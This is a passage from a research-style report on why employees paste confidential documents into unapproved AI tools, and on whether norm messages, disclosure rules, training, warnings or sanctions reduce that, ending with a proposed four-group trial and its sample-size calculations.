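A security manager might find that seven in ten employees have put company documents into unapproved AI tools, and email everyone the figure to show how serious the problem is. Those employees would learn that their behavior is normal, and the rest would learn that they are in the minority. In the electricity study, heavy users learned that they used more than average, so they had a lower level to move toward. Here the average employee breaks the rules, so the figure doesn't give rule-breakers a better norm to move toward.

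Such an email could do harm by changing the behavior of only a few people. In a hypothetical workplace of 100 employees, 70 each paste in four documents a month, 280 in total. If ten of the other 30 conclude that pasting is normal and start doing the same, they add 40. The original 70 would have to cut back by a seventh to keep the total at 280.

The email also reveals that 70 people have broken the rule and still work there, which makes punishment look unlikely. This effect is separate from the norm's effect and could be larger. But some employees may have thought that everybody broke the rule, and the email would lower their estimate to seven in ten. Others may not have known the rule and will learn it from the email. Nobody has tested such an announcement on AI use, so the other trials make the backfire effect a plausible risk but don't establish it.

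Telling people that a desirable behaviour is common can also backfire. In the last chapter of his thesis, Bogard found that people who noticed an attempt to influence them inferred that somebody had seen a problem, and therefore that the encouraged behaviour was uncommon. They did so even when the message reported that the behaviour was common. An email announcing that nine in ten colleagues never paste client data into AI tools may make staff wonder why the company sent it.

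One way to avoid this is to leave out the general message. Dimant and Shalvi propose influencing the people who can enforce a norm instead of everyone. They call this meta-nudging and have so far developed it mainly in theory. In the procurement office, that person is the manager. If she asked which account the very quick summary came from before thanking its author, the team would learn what she minds without anyone announcing a percentage.

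An employer that wants to send a message should probably report what staff approve of rather than what they do. If 70% of staff have pasted documents into an AI tool but 80% think they shouldn't, the 80% figure is the useful one, though staff who see the pasting every day may not believe it. If most staff have pasted in documents and see nothing wrong with it, no true statement about their opinions will make them more careful, so the employer has to give them another reason to stop, such as a better tool or an enforced rule.

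## Trials of written rules, and how they compare with norms

When employees have no mistaken beliefs about the norm for a message to correct, an employer may have to rely on a written rule, but researchers have run very few trials of rules about AI. Researchers know more about other workplace rules, because many companies require yearly security training, send staff fake phishing emails and monitor employees' internet use.

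### Requiring staff to disclose AI use

In *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when managers learn that staff have used ChatGPT. Two master's students with consulting experience wrote four research briefs (drafts that a consulting firm prepares when a potential client invites proposals) without AI, then revised each one with ChatGPT. Ninety-two managers at a large consulting firm read both versions of one or two briefs. The researchers randomly assigned the managers to two classrooms and told only one group how the students had produced each version.

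| | Managers who were not told | Managers who were told |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the students had used ChatGPT for the version revised with it | 78% | 84% |
| Thought the students had used ChatGPT for the version they wrote alone | 73% | 44% |
| Quality of the ChatGPT version compared with the other (scale from 1 to 7) | 0.39 higher | 0.17 higher (could be chance) |
| Estimated working time for the ChatGPT version compared with the other | About the same | About a quarter less |

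Without disclosure, the managers could not tell the versions apart and suspected ChatGPT in about three-quarters of cases. Disclosure helped a good deal, but 44% of the managers still thought the students had used ChatGPT for the version they wrote alone. The managers had never met the students, so they may have had little reason to believe the students' disclosures.

Disclosure also reduced the credit students got for their time. Managers who knew about ChatGPT thought the revised version had taken less time, although it had taken more because the students started from a finished brief. In an ordinary office, the managers' guess would more often be right. The ChatGPT version also lost its clear lead in quality when managers knew about it, but the 0.22-point difference between the two classrooms could be chance. Still, an employee who expects to get credit for fewer hours has a reason not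 to disclose AI use, even when a rule requires it.

In this experiment, the researchers decided what the managers would learn, so nobody had to obey a disclosure rule. The results show what managers would learn if every employee complied. Suppose that a rule requires analysts to disclose AI use, and that they use AI for 80 of 100 briefs but disclose it for only half of those 80. Of the 60 briefs without a disclosure, 40 still involved AI. A manager who used to suspect every brief may now trust these 60 and check them less.

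Yang and colleagues also asked managers how willing they were to let analysts use ChatGPT. Managers who worried more about leaks and false information were less willing, but this difference almost disappeared when the use of ChatGPT was disclosed. Disclosure might therefore help a company that wants more staff to use AI, but reassuring managers does not in itself make the work safer. The researchers did not measure whether managers checked the disclosed briefs more carefully or asked what data the students had entered.

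The researchers call company AI policies the "most effective means" of dealing with these problems, though they did not compare policies with anything else. They recommend combining a disclosure duty with monitoring, shared responsibility for mistakes, and a way of crediting work done with ChatGPT. Crediting the work fits their results but is also untested. They suggest relying on experienced managers, who rated the ChatGPT version more favourably even when they knew ChatGPT had been used. But this finding rests on about 19 managers, whom the researchers selected partly because they had not marked down the students' effort.

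### Training and warnings

Training is the usual way to make staff aware of a rule. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health in which 19,789 employees received one fake phishing email a month for eight months. Employees in four groups saw a training page if they clicked on the link, while those in the fifth saw an error message.

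The untrained group clicked on roughly 14% of the emails, and the trained groups averaged 1.7 percentage points less. Training cut clicks on a message about a login problem from 3.4% to about 1%, but about 31% of people clicked on a message about vacation policy with or without training.

Most employees received little training. Only those who clicked on a fake email saw the training page, about one in ten in a typical month, and over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later fake email, but careful people may be both more likely to finish the training and less likely to click. If so, an employer who counts only the people who finished would overestimate the training's effect.

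The organization also required annual security training, and on average about 84% of employees were up to date. How recently employees had trained made no detectable difference to whether they clicked. Ho and colleagues compared recent with less recent training, so they could have missed a benefit that lasted for years. Still, the 84% figure measures compliance with the training rule and is little evidence of whether anyone became harder to fool. Similarly, the number of staff who have completed a company's AI course is little evidence of whether they use AI more safely.

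Phishing training is an imperfect comparison for rules on AI use, because phishing emails are designed to deceive. An employee who pastes a supply contract into her personal AI account knows what she is pasting, so a short explanation of the rule might do more for her than phishing training did for the hospital staff. It would probably do little for someone who already knows the rule and is in a hurry.

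Frank, Tharwat and Pocher (2025), in *Far Enough to Share*, asked 198 ChatGPT users how likely they were to do the same as an employee who broke a company rule. In the published version of the story, the employee knows he must anonymize sensitive data and has done so before, but skips it this time because he has a deadline. The researchers varied how close or remote a security incident seemed, but did not test what people would do without the rule. They report that remote incidents made people more willing to copy the employee, though their published analysis does not directly compare the remote versions with the close ones. They also excluded 63 people who found the story unrealistic, who may have been the least likely to break the rule.

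Frank and colleagues' results suggest that a warning might work better if it described a recent leak in the reader's own department. It might also work better if it appeared at the moment of the decision. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that uses a second AI model to review each exchange with a chatbot. The tool flags problems such as false confidence, possibly invented information and private information, but doesn't block anything. In a two-week study with 45 frequent chatbot users, nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this did not necessarily lead to noticeable changes in behaviour. The study had no randomized control group, so the greater awareness might have come partly from taking part in a study about AI risks.

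The tool was not designed for offices, and it would suit some kinds of risky AI use better than others. Because it reviews an exchange only after the chatbot has answered, it could stop an employee from forwarding an invented figure but not from sending the chatbot a confidential contract. By default, it also chooses a reviewing model from a different company than the one that runs the chatbot, so if the procurement officer used it, a second AI provider would receive the contract text.

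Asking people to confirm an action beforehand may work better than telling them about a problem afterwards. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, which covers 53 publications on deterrence at work, includes a 2015 study by Glassman and colleagues of an internet filter. The filter could block a site, limit the time spent on it, or ask employees to confirm that they wanted to continue. Asking for confirmation reduced personal browsing most. Similarly, when somebody pastes a long document into an unapproved chatbot, an employer could display a message asking whether the document contains client data, with a link to the approved chatbot. But people may give up online shopping more readily than a chatbot that would save them an hour.

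The phishing trial also shows why a company can't measure a policy's effect just by counting sensitive prompts before and after announcing it. The share of employees who clicked ranged from 1.8% for the least tempting email to 30.8% for the most tempting, a far larger difference than training made. If the procurement department publishes its AI rule in March and the busy season for tenders ends in April, sensitive prompts will fall then even if nobody has read the rule. Only a comparison with similar staff who did not get the rule can separate its effect from the season's.

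### What security surveys say about norms and punishment

Research on why employees follow information security policies suggests that compliance is more closely related to norms than to expected detection or punishment. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, 2019) combined 95 papers on the question. An earlier version, a 2017 conference paper by Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, covered 25 studies and estimated how strongly each factor is related to compliance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship. The estimate was 0.54 for normative beliefs (roughly what employees think others do or expect of them), 0.41 for the expected chance of detection, 0.33 for expecting punishment and 0.11 for the severity of punishment.

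All the studies measured compliance with a written policy, and none compared offices that had a rule with offices that had only a norm, so they do not show that norms work better than policies. At most, the estimates show that among people who already have a rule, those who think others expect them to follow it are more likely to say they will.

This evidence comes mostly from questionnaires. Of the 25 studies, 21 measured whether people intended to comply and five measured whether they already did (one measured both). Employees who like to seem conscientious may report both that their colleagues expect compliance and that they comply, which would produce a strong relationship between the two answers even if colleagues had no influence.

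The advantage of norms also shrinks when the policy is specific. Their score was 0.63 in studies of security policies in general, but 0.20 in studies of specific rules, such as those on backups or anti-spyware software. A rule that confidential contracts may go only into the managed workspace is also specific. However, employees sometimes see colleagues using a chatbot but rarely see whether they have made a backup, so norms might matter more for AI than for backups.

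The low score for severe punishment is also unstable. According to the summary of deterrence studies, the 2019 analysis put both the certainty of detection and the severity of punishment between 0.30 and 0.50. That analysis covered more papers and, according to the summary, included studies of violations, which the 2017 version left out. *Reliable Behavioural Factors in the Information Security* (2017), another synthesis of the research, put norms, certainty of detection and severity of punishment in the same weak category. It tested which effects reliably exceed a minimum size, so the true effects could still differ, but it gives no reason to rank norms above sanctions.

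Cram and colleagues noted in 2017 that the attitudes and norms at the top of their ranking of predictors are probably the hardest for managers to change. Suppose, generously, that the estimates of 0.54 for norms and 0.41 for detection are entirely causal. If a poster campaign strengthens perceived norms by a tenth of a standard deviation, compliance rises by about 0.05 standard deviations (0.54 × 0.1). If new monitoring raises the expected chance of detection by half a standard deviation, compliance rises by about 0.2 (0.41 × 0.5). These shifts are invented, but an employer choosing between the two measures needs to know the real shifts as well as the estimates.

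Studies of sanctions also have weaknesses. Of the 53 publications in the summary, 49 relied entirely on self-reports. One of these, a survey by Silic and colleagues (2017), found that formal penalties, colleagues' disapproval and shame all failed to deter people from intending to use unapproved technology, the behaviour on the list most similar to shadow AI. In a 2014 scenario experiment by Trinkle and colleagues, a social networking policy made people less likely to say they would play online games on a work computer, as did awareness of logging and monitoring. This is some evidence that a written code of conduct can matter, but participants gave up nothing by saying they would refuse a hypothetical game.

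Only two of the 53 publications relied on company records of what employees did. One was the study of the internet filter. In the other, Hensel and Kacprzak (2021) found that punishing employees who broke an internet rule also changed the behaviour of unpunished colleagues. The effect lasted for the three months until the data ended, but the study had no control group.

In *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior* (2023), Jiang, Siponen and colleagues compared employees in a real workplace before and after monitoring and found a less lasting benefit. Monitoring's effect on personal internet use faded, but its harm to voluntary effort beyond what the job requires persisted. An employer that monitors prompts could likewise end up with the old habits and less of the goodwill it needs for staff to report their own mistakes with AI.

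### How a rule can change a norm

A rule can change what people believe others approve of. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger tested this for laws in *Law and Norms* (2023), using vignette experiments with about 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China. They asked how socially acceptable people considered acts on either side of a legal threshold. The act itself hardly changes at the threshold. For example, driving one mile an hour above a speed limit is barely more dangerous than driving one below it. If people find it much less acceptable, the law has probably influenced the norm.

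They concluded that laws can change norms, and their results fit a model in which people care what others infer about them. Breaking a well-known law makes a person look less considerate, so others disapprove more. In an office, a buyer who pastes a tender into her personal AI account could seem merely busy when there is no rule against it, but once everyone has received a clear rule, she could seem willing to put the company at risk to save ten minutes.

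Company rules can be less well known than laws, though. Everybody knows that speed limits exist, but earlier surveys found many employees unsure what their AI policy allows, if they know it exists. If the procurement officer's colleagues have never read the rule on the intranet, they will not think less of her for breaking it. The rule has to reach the whole team, and each person has to know that the others have seen it. A two-minute announcement in a team meeting might achieve this better than an email that each person could have deleted.

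People also learn about norms from enforcement. Bregant, Caruso and Shaw (2019) study what people infer about an act when someone punishes it, and suggest that punishment may be a special case of information about norms, one that carries moral weight. If the manager of the procurement team quietly asks someone to delete a conversation, only that person learns from it. If she explains to the team why she asked, the others learn what she minds, and perhaps also that it is wrong. If she sees the same thing again and says nothing, they learn that the rule is a formality. In this way, a rule that leaders ignore could do more harm than no rule.

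Some of the security surveys fit this account. In a 2018 survey by Chen and colleagues, the severity of punishment was related to the intention to comply only indirectly, partly through what employees thought others were doing. Merhi and Ahluwalia (2019) found that employees who expected severe punishment were more likely to think that others complied, and those who expected detection were also more likely to see compliance as a moral matter. These surveys were taken at a single time, so the influence may run the other way, with employees who see others complying assuming that the company is strict.

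If punishment does work partly through norms, researchers can easily underestimate its effect. In a survey by Guo and Yuan (2012), company sanctions seemed to deter violations, but not once the analysis accounted for the workgroup's disapproval and employees' own consciences. The sanctions may still matter, because if workgroups learn what to disapprove of from a company's penalties, holding their disapproval constant hides the effect.

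The earlier model of a worker who gains 3 points by pasting client data can include a rule. She now pastes it when

3 > 10 × believed share of disapproving colleagues + chance of being caught × penalty.

Suppose she starts out thinking that nobody disapproves and nobody will catch her. A rule with a 5% chance of being caught and a penalty of 20 points gives her an expected loss of 1 point. A message that convinces her that 20% of colleagues disapprove gives her a loss of 2 points. She keeps pasting if she faces only one of them. Together they give her a loss of 3 points, which is at least as much as she gains from pasting, so she stops. Separate trials of the rule and the message would both find no effect on her, and an employer might wrongly abandon both.

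Rules and norms can also work against each other. Li and colleagues (2010) found that the threat of severe punishment was associated with a stronger intention to follow an internet policy among employees with very weak personal objections to internet abuse, but with a weaker intention among those with moderate or strong objections. Those who objected more may have resented a threat aimed at people unlike themselves. A company whose staff are already careful with client data could lose some of their goodwill by announcing that anyone who pastes it into an AI tool will be fired.

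### Whether norms or rules work better

No published trial appears to have compared norm messages with a written policy for safe AI use. Comparing the 1.7-point benefit of phishing training with the 9-point rise in sign-ups when Saudi husbands learned what their neighbours thought would reveal little about norms and rules, because the trials differ in so many ways. For example, the employees had to recognize a trick every month for eight months, whereas the husbands chose once, in private, a few minutes after learning their neighbours' views.

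It is therefore unproven whether norms or policies work better for AI. They are hard to compare partly because they serve different purposes. The procurement officer can't learn from a norm message whether a contract with the prices blacked out still counts as confidential. Somebody has to decide that and write it down. Even with a written rule, she may expect her manager to be irritated if she follows it and misses the three o'clock meeting.

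### A trial that would compare them

The comparison needs four groups. One gets no intervention, one gets a written policy, one gets a true message about what colleagues approve of, and one gets both. The last group is needed to detect any workers who, like the one in the model, stop risky AI use only when they get both the policy and the message.

Researchers should randomize whole teams rather than individuals, since employees who receive the policy will mention it to their colleagues. They should also survey every team before assigning it to a group, because a message saying that most colleagues object to pasting client data can be used only in teams where that is true. The trial should include only those teams, so its results would not apply to teams with more relaxed attitudes.

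The main outcome could be the share of workers who send at least one sensitive prompt to an unapproved account within two months. Suppose that 20% do so without an intervention, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%, using the usual 5% two-sided test. Ignoring teams, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900 workers.

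Members of a team tend to behave alike, so ten workers from one team provide less information than ten from different teams. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between members of the same team, the number of workers needed rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 1,300 per group. Four groups need about 5,200 workers in 520 teams. Few employers are that large, so several would have to take part, each with teams in all four groups.

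Those numbers are enough to find out whether the policy or the message beats doing nothing by 5 points, but not which is better unless the two differ by about as much. If the policy brought the share down to 15% and the message to 17%, telling them apart would take about 5,300 workers per group, or 7,600 with the adjustment for teams. Detecting the same proportional fall also takes more workers when the starting rate is lower. Frank and colleagues cite a report on 10,000 employees in which 6% had put sensitive information into generative AI tools. Detecting a fall from 6% to 4.5% would take about 3,500 workers per group, even without the adjustment for teams. If researchers can recruit only 5,200 workers, they should say in advance that they are testing whether each intervention works and may not be able to rank them.

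Counting sensitive prompts is harder than counting clicks on a link. Suppose the monitoring software wrongly flags 6% of harmless prompts, the invented rate from the earlier example. A worker who sends 50 harmless prompts then has a 95% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.94⁵⁰), so nearly everyone in every group would seem to have leaked something. Reviewers who don't know which group each worker is in would have to check the flagged prompts.

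The checkers also need permission to read the prompts. Yang and colleagues describe a 2024 ruling by the Hamburg Labour Court that an employer that lets staff use ChatGPT through personal accounts is not monitoring them if it does not know who uses it, when or how much. An employer that logged prompts for a trial would know all of that. Monitoring alone can change behaviour for a while, so it should start in all four groups well before the policy and the message go out, and continue long enough to show whether any effect fades.

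Researchers testing a written policy should count every worker they assigned to a group, including those who never use AI. A clear policy might encourage cautious people to start using chatbots. If the analysis covered only AI users, these newcomers would make the policy group look safer even if existing users hadn't changed their habits. The researchers should also report the total number of sensitive prompts per worker, which could rise even if each use became safer.

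Staff could send fewer sensitive prompts without checking what chatbots produce or telling anyone that they used them. To measure checking, the researchers could ask someone who does not know which group each report came from to compare a random sample of finished reports with the source documents. To measure disclosure, they could ask the people who received the reports whether they knew AI had helped, and compare their answers with the logs.

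The researchers should also ask all four groups, before and after, what they think their colleagues do and approve of. If the policy alone makes staff think more of their colleagues object to pasting contracts, and sensitive prompts fall, the rule may have worked partly by changing the norm. If sensitive prompts fall but those beliefs do not change, fear of being caught or a better understanding of the rule is a more likely explanation.

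The policy could also lead staff to use AI on their phones, which the logs would miss. The researchers could ask volunteers in each group to share their personal ChatGPT histories, as the participants on Prolific did, because these include what people typed on their phones. Workers who had broken the rule would be the least likely to volunteer, especially in the groups that had just received it. If many more people refused in those groups than in the others, any fall in the risky use recorded in the logs would be suspect.
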